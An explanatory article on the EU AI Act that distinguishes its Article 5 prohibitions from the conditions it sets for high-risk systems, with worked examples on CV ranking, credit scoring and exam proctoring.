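# The misconception that the EU AI Act bans high-risk AI systems

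## What the Act prohibits and what it allows on conditions

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and came into force on 1 August 2024. It allows companies to sell and use "high-risk" AI systems in the EU if they meet certain conditions, although people often describe it as a ban on such systems. These include software that sorts CVs, scores loan applicants or marks exams. As of December 2026, the conditions have not started to apply. The Act's bans, set out in Article 5, cover a separate, short list of practices, such as indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database.

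In its overview of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts AI systems into four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Unacceptable risk covers the practices prohibited by Article 5. High risk covers the systems classified as such under Article 6, mostly through a list in Annex III. Transparency risk covers systems such as chatbots, whose makers must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most AI in use, such as spam filters, falls under minimal or no risk.

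The Act lists prohibited practices in Article 5 and high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives a different reason for each list. The prohibited practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values", while the high-risk uses carry a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights that the Act treats as one companies can manage. Only new legislation can change Article 5, but the Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them by itself unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects.

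Chapter III of the Act sets out how providers (the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name) must build and document high-risk systems, and how deployers (the employers, banks and schools that use them) must run them. These rules would serve little purpose if high-risk systems could not be sold.

### The Article 5 list

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law that goes by the name Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended Article 5(1), which appears in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has ten lettered points. They prohibit:

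- (a) using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm;
- (b) exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same threshold of harm;
- (ba) generating or altering realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent;
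- (bb) generating or altering child sexual abuse material, unless a defence under national law applies, as it can for police investigations;
- (c) social scoring, meaning the rating of people over time by their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
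- (e) building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- (h) real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as live facial recognition, outside a few permitted purposes.

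Most of these points cover the sale of a system as well as its use. Point (h) covers only use and has the longest set of exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use, in advance except in urgent cases. So even here the Act bans a practice without banning the underlying technology. Point (h) does not apply when police later run a face search on recorded footage. The European Commission gives retroactively identifying a shoplifter as an example of a high-risk use.

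The new points, (ba) and (bb), took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that day in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Almost any image generator could produce such material if a user tried hard enough, and a new paragraph, 1a, deals with this. A provider breaks the rule if it means the system to produce the material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A general image generator with working safeguards therefore stays legal.

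Sources give different totals for the Act's prohibited practices. The original Act listed eight, in points (a) to (h). *EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces that text. For the current text, nine and ten are both correct. The European Commission counts nine because it groups intimate images and child sexual abuse material together as its ninth prohibition, while *eu ai act prohibited practices*, a compliance guide, counts each lettered point and gets ten.

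### How a system becomes high-risk

Most of the systems in this debate become high-risk through Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex has eight areas, and the European Commission gives an example for each:

- biometrics (the shoplifter search);
- critical infrastructure (safety components in transport);
- education (scoring exams);
- employment (sorting CVs);
- essential private and public services (credit scoring);
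- law enforcement (assessing the reliability of evidence);
- migration, asylum and border control (examining visa applications);
- justice and democratic processes (helping to prepare court rulings).

Within each area Annex III names particular uses. A university's timetabling software is not high-risk just because a university runs it.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. The same text-sorting model could be high-risk in a product for screening job applicants but not in one for sorting customer complaints.

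A system can match an entry in Annex III and still escape the label. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- it improves the result of something a human has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted document;
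- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

These exemptions don't apply to an Annex III system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their work performance, economic situation or behaviour. Many scoring and ranking tools do this, so the exemptions are much narrower in practice than they first appear.

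The provider makes this judgment itself. If it concludes that its system is exempt, Article 6(4) requires it to write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to the authorities on request. The Omnibus reduced the information the provider must register but kept the duty to register.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

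### When the rules apply

The dates below are current and come from Article 113, as given in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The fines are the maximums set in Article 99.

| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, the original eight points | 2 February 2025 | EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 5, points (ba) and (bb) | 2 December 2026 | EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
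| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Under the original Act, the Annex III duties would have started on 2 August 2026, and many pages written before that summer still give the old date. The legislators postponed the duties because neither the technical standards that companies need to comply nor the national authorities that would supervise those companies were ready in time.

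As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply, so a company that sells a CV-ranking tool in the EU does not have to meet them. The Omnibus also postponed the classification rules in Article 6. The company must still obey Article 5 and every other law that covers its product.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the Omnibus's recitals, this exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not apply to the Act's prohibitions, so a school that bought an emotion detector in 2023 cannot keep using it in classrooms.

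### Fines, withdrawal and other law

Eduverse's annotated copy of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, lists maximum fines of EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and EUR 15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk duties. The higher figure applies, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so a company with a turnover of EUR 1 billion could be fined up to EUR 70 million for a prohibited practice and up to EUR 30 million for most other breaches. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower figure. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, for breaches of the high-risk duties but not for breaches of Article 5.

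What triggers the fines matters more here than their size. A company that engages in a practice prohibited by Article 5 is fined for the practice itself, whereas a bank with a high-risk credit-scoring system is fined only if it neglects one of its duties.

There is some truth in the talk of a ban, though. Once the duties apply, a provider may not put a high-risk system on the market unless the system meets the Act's requirements and the provider has shown this in a conformity assessment. If a system doesn't comply, Article 79 lets national authorities order the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. For some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office has these powers instead. A withdrawal will feel a lot like a ban to the vendor, but the vendor can fix the system and return to the market, and competitors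 whose products comply can keep selling. A company engaged in a prohibited practice has no such option, because no assessment or paperwork makes an Article 5 practice lawful, as *eu ai act prohibited practices* points out.

Classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU law or under national law, as Recital 63 of the Act states. Annex III likewise covers biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under relevant EU or national law. Article 2 leaves the GDPR in place and lets member states keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does.

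Article 5 also does not list every illegal use of AI, because Article 5(8) preserves the prohibitions in other EU laws. During the review behind the European Commission's 2026 report, one member state suggested that the list might also need to cover AI systems for developing or distributing malware. The Commission thought existing EU legislation seemed to address that risk well enough. Similarly, point (f) does not prohibit a shop from reading customers' emotions from their faces, since customers are neither at work nor at school, and Annex III treats emotion recognition as high-risk. But the shop still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to process the images, and a data protection authority can order it to stop if it has none.

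## Hiring: what a tool that ranks applicants must do

Suppose a company sells a program that reads the CVs for a vacancy, scores each one against the job description and shows the recruiter the top five. The company is the provider, and an employer that buys the program is the deployer.

### Why the top-five tool is high-risk

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems meant for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, gives the example of a matching tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, labels such as "high fit" and rankings such as "top 5 candidates". The Commission considers this tool high-risk even though recruiters can review and override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision and could place women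 or people with disabilities lower.

So the vendor cannot avoid the high-risk label by having a human make the final decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) makes the same point about employers. Calling the ranking "preparatory" doesn't help either, because according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, that exemption doesn't cover a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. And a program that scores people on their likely performance at work profiles them, which rules out all four exemptions.

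Other recruitment tools get different answers from the Commission:

| Tool | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers in an online assessment | High-risk | The scores decide who gets an interview |
| Targets job adverts at particular social media users | High-risk | It affects who hears about the vacancy |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It only handles logistics |
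| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | It does not affect current applicants |
| Advises a candidate on tailoring a CV | Outside point 4(a) | The candidate controls it, not the employer |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts | Outside point 4(a) | It does not select anyone |

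The vendor of an "exempt" tool still has to write down its reasoning and register the tool, while the vendor of a tool that is "outside", such as the CV adviser, has neither duty. A single product can also have both exempt and high-risk functions. The Commission exempts software that only organises CV contents into a database that recruiters can search, but software that searches a database and generates a shortlist is high-risk.

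These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, and no final version seems to have followed by early December 2026, so details could still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the classification of the top-five tool hardly depends on the guidelines, because Annex III itself lists filtering applications.

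### What the vendor must do before selling it

The duties below apply from December 2027. The first is risk management. Under Article 9, the vendor must identify how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks to an acceptable level, and test the tool against metrics it chose beforehand. It must keep doing this for as long as the tool is in use. For a CV ranker, the obvious danger is discrimination. A model that learns from an employer's past decisions may learn to mark down career breaks, which would hurt mothers in particular. The vendor must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter with 800 applications looking only at the top five names.

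Article 10 requires the vendor's training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which employers will use the tool. A ranker trained on the CVs of American programmers may do badly at ranking Polish nurses. The vendor must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

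To check whether the tool treats disabled applicants or ethnic minorities unfairly, the vendor needs to know who belongs to these groups, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus addresses this in a new Article 4a, which replaces an earlier provision in Article 10. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a provider may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Employers may run such checks under the same safeguards but do not have to. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive categories, so the vendor can compare men's and women's scores without relying on Article 4a.

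Article 11 requires technical documentation that explains how the tool works, what data went into it and how it performed in tests, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies. Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may use a shorter form, which the Commission has to draw up. Article 12 also requires the tool to keep automatic logs. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, the logs should help to show which version of the tool ranked the CV and what it produced.

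Under Article 13, the instructions for the employer must state the tool's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. For example, a recruiter in Lisbon needs to know if the vendor has tested the tool only on CVs in English and German.

Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that a person can oversee it effectively. The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. The Act mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. A screen that shows five names and hides the rest would be hard to defend. The vendor could instead show the reasons for each score and let the recruiter open any CV and change the order.

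Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The vendor has to choose a measure, perhaps agreement with experienced recruiters, and declare it in the instructions. Security includes resistance to manipulation by applicants, who might hide text in a CV that the software reads but a person does not see.

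Besides these duties, which concern the product, Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, with written procedures for areas including design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. The system's scale should match the size of the firm. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, a standard on quality management came out that month, while the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it comply with the matching part of the Act.

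### The vendor assesses its own tool

Before selling the tool, the vendor must put it through a conformity assessment. For employment tools, Article 43 prescribes the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which the vendor carries out itself, without an inspection by a regulator. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

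If the tool meets the requirements, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, puts the CE mark on the tool under Article 48 (a digital mark is enough for software) and registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49. It can then start selling the tool without approval from any authority. Outside bodies are involved mainly with products under Annex I and some biometric systems.

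A careless vendor can pass its own assessment, so the Act relies on checks after the sale to catch this. Authorities can demand the documentation, which the vendor must keep for ten years. The vendor must also monitor how the tool performs in use and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegally screening out older applicants could count. A substantial modification, such as a change of purpose, requires a new assessment.

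### What the employer owes, and what applicants can ask for

The employer's duties under Article 26 are lighter. It must:

- use the tool according to the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in, such as the job description, are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and stop using it and alert the vendor and the authorities if it appears to put people's rights at risk;
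- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell staff and their representatives before using the tool on them, for instance to fill a post internally.

Some employers must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so a city council hiring clerks would have to do it, but a furniture shop would not. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

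An employer can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. Article 25 treats a company as the provider if it changes an ordinary AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A firm that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants would probably fall under this rule. The Omnibus requires the original developer to help such a firm with documentation and technical access, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

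Applicants get two rights. Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Telling an applicant only where the software ranked them would not be enough. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but since the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027, applicants probably can't use it before then.

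Data protection law already limits fully automated rejections, and authorities may enforce it against recruiters earlier. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of their joint enforcement action in 2027.

### A tool that is already on sale

Suppose the vendor launched the top-five tool in 2025 and has not significantly changed its design since. The exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market then covers both the vendor and any private employer that uses the tool. Someone who applies to two employers with similar software in 2028 could therefore have a right to an explanation from only one of them.

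How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change in design. A recital of the original Act equates this with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the tool's purpose. That definition fits older tools badly, because they never went through an assessment. Changing the colour of a button clearly doesn't count, but replacing the model that produces the scores probably does. AI vendors replace their models often, so many of these tools may lose the exemption fairly quickly.

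### If the tool reads emotions

Suppose the vendor adds video interviews, and the software infers from applicants' faces and voices how enthusiastic or nervous they are. This one feature moves the product from Annex III to Article 5, where point (f) bans emotion recognition in the workplace.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret "workplace" broadly enough that the Act's ban on inferring emotions there also covers candidates during selection and hiring. The guidelines are not binding, but this reading fits the reasons for the ban given in the Act's recitals. Software may not infer emotions reliably, since people express them differently across cultures and situations, and there is an imbalance of power at work. Applicants face a similar imbalance, because someone who needs a job is in a weak position to refuse a video interview.

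The Commission applies the ban on inferring emotions only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of moving. It does not cover all camera systems or personality scores. Software that guesses enthusiasm from the wording of a cover letter falls outside the ban, though it would still be high-risk if it helped to select candidates. Physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. The Service Desk gives the example of a camera system that measures the eyesight and reaction speed of candidates for pilot jobs. The Commission classes it as high-risk, and the vendor may sell it if it meets the usual conditions.

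Point (f) has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. For example, it does not accept general monitoring of employees' stress as a medical reason. A recruiter who wants to know whether a sales candidate seems keen has no medical or safety reason, and the applicant's consent makes no difference. The vendor has to remove the feature before it can sell the CV ranker again.

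### Does the cost amount to a ban?

The best defence of the claim that the EU bans high-risk AI is economic. If meeting all these duties costs more than a vendor can earn, permission to sell is worth little. A small company with three customers might reasonably take this view.

Cost estimates vary a lot. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. It expected users to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These were forecasts based on a draft law. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), a news article, attributes to the Commission a more recent estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. That figure is second-hand and may not cover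 the same items, so it is weak evidence that costs have risen.

The most alarming cost estimates came from Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a smaller firm with one high-risk system up to €400,000. To reach the €31 billion figure, he took an overhead of 17% from the study behind the Commission's own estimate and applied it to AI spending in general. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who had worked on that study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, a small share of the total, and that the 17% figure applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. Most serious vendors already test and document their products.

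The reply is convincing about the €31 billion but less convincing about the small firm. Much of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, which a start-up may well have to do. The Omnibus has since eased that duty and the documentation requirements for small firms, but nobody knows how much money this saves them.

These costs don't amount to a ban, because the vendor bears most of them once per product and can spread them over its customers. Even at €40,400, a vendor with 200 customers would need to recover about €200 from each. The costs favour large vendors and may keep some start-ups out of recruitment. That is a fair criticism of the Act, but the result would be a market with fewer sellers, whereas Article 5 leaves no lawful market for software that reads applicants' emotions. All of these figures are forecasts because the duties have not started,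 and an older tool that keeps its exemption under Article 111(2) will not face these costs.

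## Credit scoring and education: permitted uses that border on banned ones

The CV ranker in the hiring example fell under Article 5 only when its vendor added a feature that reads emotions. Credit scoring, even without an added feature, sounds much like the "social scoring" that Article 5(1)(c) bans, because it judges people by their past behaviour and leads lenders to refuse some of them loans.

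### Which credit models are high-risk

Point 5(b) of Annex III, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Annexes*, covers AI systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A credit agency's scoring model is high-risk even if the agency never lends money and another company decides on the loan. The exemptions in Article 6(3) don't apply to systems that profile people, and predicting whether someone will repay is profiling.

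A bank may run a dozen models on the same customer, and the Commission's draft leaves several of them out of point 5(b):

- models that score companies, even when the owner's own finances back the loan;
- models that only set the interest rate, even if they use an existing credit score;
- models that value a house or other collateral;
- models that watch existing loans for signs of default, for the bank's own risk management;
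- models for services that the Commission considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans.

The last of these is the least certain. The heading of point 5 mentions essential services but point 5(b) does not, so the Court of Justice could treat a travel loan like any other credit.

The fraud exception applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. A tool that spots forged payslips qualifies, even if the lender then uses its findings to assess the applicant. A model that mainly estimates whether people will repay does not qualify just because it also flags odd applications.

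### The tests for social scoring

A system falls under the ban in Article 5(1)(c) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
2. The resulting score leads to worse treatment for some of them.
3. That treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

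An ordinary credit score easily meets the first two conditions. The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* classify paying debts as social behaviour, and income, address and level of debt as personal characteristics. Refusing someone a loan is clearly worse treatment. Whether a credit model is legal under Article 5 therefore depends on the third condition.

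The ban on social scoring applies only if the score uses unrelated data or leads to a disproportionate response, and the Commission gives examples of both. A welfare agency uses unrelated data if it estimates the risk of benefit fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from behaviour on social media. A city's response is disproportionate if it withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

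The ban covers private companies as well as governments. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a company if the score still plays a sufficiently important role in the decision.

### One loan model with two sets of data

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide who gets a loan for home repairs. The first version uses applicants' income, expenses, current debts and repayment history. Someone who has missed several payments gets a low score and no loan. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover this kind of scoring, provided the data are relevant to creditworthiness and the lender follows consumer protection law. The model is high-risk, and the bank may use it under the Act's usual conditions for such systems.

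The second version uses the same algorithm but adds data on applicants' social lives, such as whom they follow online and how often they volunteer. It would very likely fall under the ban, because the Commission's examples of prohibited scoring include a credit agency that decides on housing loans using "unrelated personal characteristics".

The Commission asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score, which is a different question from whether they improve it. If the second version predicts defaults better, the bank could argue that the strong correlation makes the data relevant. But the ban would then cover only data that are useless for prediction, which lenders have little reason to use anyway.

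Consumer credit law settles many of these cases. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It bars them from using information from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. The Commission treats these rules as evidence of what counts as related data under the AI Act.

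The use of postcodes in credit scoring remains unsettled. The European Commission's 2026 draft mentions age, education and place of residence as data that a creditworthiness assessment may use. Yet a person's address is not obviously a financial circumstance, and it can stand in for ethnic origin, which makes discrimination law relevant. A bank that wants to use postcodes should be ready to justify them, because the provider and the deployer have to show during an inspection that their scoring is legitimate. The records that the high-risk rules require would help with this.

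A model can also meet the definitions of both a high-risk system and a prohibited practice. The Commission's draft states that the prohibition prevails when an employment tool meets both, and nothing suggests that credit models would be treated differently.

### What a lender must assess before using the model

Unlike the furniture shop in the hiring example, a private bank that scores borrowers has to assess its model's impact on fundamental rights, because Article 27 extends this duty to every deployer of a system under point 5(b), and also to those that use AI to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using the model, the bank must set out:

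- how it will use the model in its lending process;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect;
- what harm those groups could suffer;
- how staff will oversee the model;
- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

For the home-repair loan, the affected groups might include self-employed people with uneven incomes and recent immigrants with no local credit history. The model could score a short history as if it were a bad one, so the bank might send such applications to a loan officer who can overrule the score.

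The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for permission. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, and it can build on a GDPR data protection impact assessment that already covers some of the questions. It must update the assessment when the facts change.

Many banks build their own models, which makes them both provider and deployer, so they also have the duties that fell on the vendor in the hiring example. Banks must already follow strict rules on their models, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes combining the AI Act with these rules as a key challenge for the sector. Article 17(4) of the Act reduces the overlap a little by treating a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law as meeting most of the duty to have a quality management system.

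Banks were pleased to get more time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), a June article in the trade publication Risk.net. The postponement did not cover the duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, which still applied from August.

### SCHUFA and the limits on automatic refusals

The first version of the loan model could comply fully with the AI Act and still violate the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human review and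 contest the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score, and the dispute went to court. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a blog series by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Court held that producing the score is profiling. It can also be an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people would have had no way to get an explanation, since the agency would not owe them one and the lender would not know how the score worked.

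So if lenders almost always refuse people below a certain score, the agency needs one of the three exceptions to produce that score. This holds even if a bank clerk routinely confirms the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court later held that people can demand meaningful information about the logic of such a decision, including the procedures and principles behind the score.

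The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, and its rules on human oversight do not give borrowers a general right to have a person make the decision. The GDPR's limits also apply already, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties. For now, the GDPR is much more useful to a borrower who wants to challenge an automatic refusal.

### The four high-risk uses in education

Point 3 of Annex III covers AI systems meant for:

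- (a) deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or assigning people to one;
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, for example by marking exams;
- (c) assessing the level of education that someone will receive or can access, for example by placing them in a beginners' or advanced class;
- (d) monitoring students during tests and detecting forbidden behaviour.

The European Commission's draft distinguishes marking that counts towards a grade from feedback on practice work. Software that proposes exam grades is high-risk. A tutoring program that corrects a pupil's practice exercises is not, unless the teacher later uses its reports to help decide the final grade. A calculator that averages marks a teacher has already given is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

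Point (d) covers only tests. A program that checks submitted homework for plagiarism falls outside it because it doesn't monitor students as they work. A face scan that only confirms the right student is sitting the exam is exempt.

One of the Commission's examples of an exempt system looks doubtful. An invigilator who suspects a student of cheating asks an AI system to analyse the student's typing and mouse movements. The Commission says this only improves the result of a completed human activity. But the system evaluates a person's behaviour from personal data, which sounds a lot like profiling, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. A vendor would be unwise to rely on this example before the final guidelines appear.

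### A camera in the exam hall

Suppose a university films its students during a written exam, and software alerts the invigilator when it detects a phone. The software is high-risk under point 3(d), and the university may use it. The vendor then adds eye tracking for online exams, to catch students who keep looking at notes beside the screen. The European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that this use is not prohibited either, because the software does not infer emotions.

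In the next update, the software also flags students who seem anxious, on the theory that cheats are nervous. The camera and footage are the same as before, but the software now infers emotions from biometric data in an educational institution, which Article 5(1)(f) prohibits. The university has to stop using the new feature, but it can keep using the software to look for phones.

The exception for medical or safety reasons would not cover catching cheats, because the Commission limits safety to protecting life and health and says that preventing theft or fraud does not count. The medical exception covers uses such as a device that helps an autistic student, but not screening students for depression. A system that fits an exception is still high-risk under the biometrics heading of Annex III, and the university must tell students that it is using it.

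Watching behaviour can be very close to inferring a state of mind. The Commission allows software that follows a student's gaze but says that using emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention" is prohibited. A report that a student looked away from the screen 14 times seems to be permitted, but if the vendor turns the same 14 glances into an "engagement score", that is probably prohibited.

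### Why the line is hard to find

Article 5 prohibits practices, while the high-risk rules classify systems, as the opening post of the Future of Privacy Forum's series points out. This is why one product can be legal in one customer's hands and illegal in another's. The Commission's 2025 guidelines contain several such pairs:

| Technology | Outside the ban | Banned | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
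| Language app that reads emotions | A student uses it privately | A school requires students to use it | Setting |
| Voice analysis in a call centre | It detects angry customers | It tracks employees' anger | Whose emotions it reads |
| Insurance scoring | Driving data raise a car premium in proportion to the risk | Unrelated bank spending data raise a life insurance premium | Data |
| Emotion recognition in teacher training | It gives feedback in a role-play | It affects the trainee's evaluation | Purpose |

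"Outside the ban" does not always mean free of conditions: the call centre's system, for example, is still high-risk.

Lawyers have found these distinctions hard to apply. *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence practices and high-risk AI systems* (2024), by the law firm CMS, says the most challenging problem in practice is keeping permitted activities from turning into prohibited ones. The paper appeared before the Commission published its guidelines, and it overstates the problem by suggesting that any high-risk use can become prohibited if it perpetuates bias or violates privacy. Article 5 contains no such general rule. For example, a biased loan model may break discrimination law and the Act's data requirements without being social scoring.

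The guidelines have only partly helped. *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the Commission interprets the prohibitions broadly and wants a case-by-case assessment. The *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, also calls for each case to be assessed individually. Case-by-case assessment suits a rule that depends on context, but it gives a bank with a borderline model little certainty in advance.

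The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails if a practice that the AI Act prohibits also meets one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Presumably the company must comply with both, since an exception in Article 22 lifts only the GDPR's own rule on automated decisions. A borrower's consent could therefore make an automatic refusal lawful under Article 22, but it would not legalise a social score. No court seems to have ruled on this, and as of early 2026 the Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under Article 5 of the AI Act.

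## Where the false claim appears and why it matters

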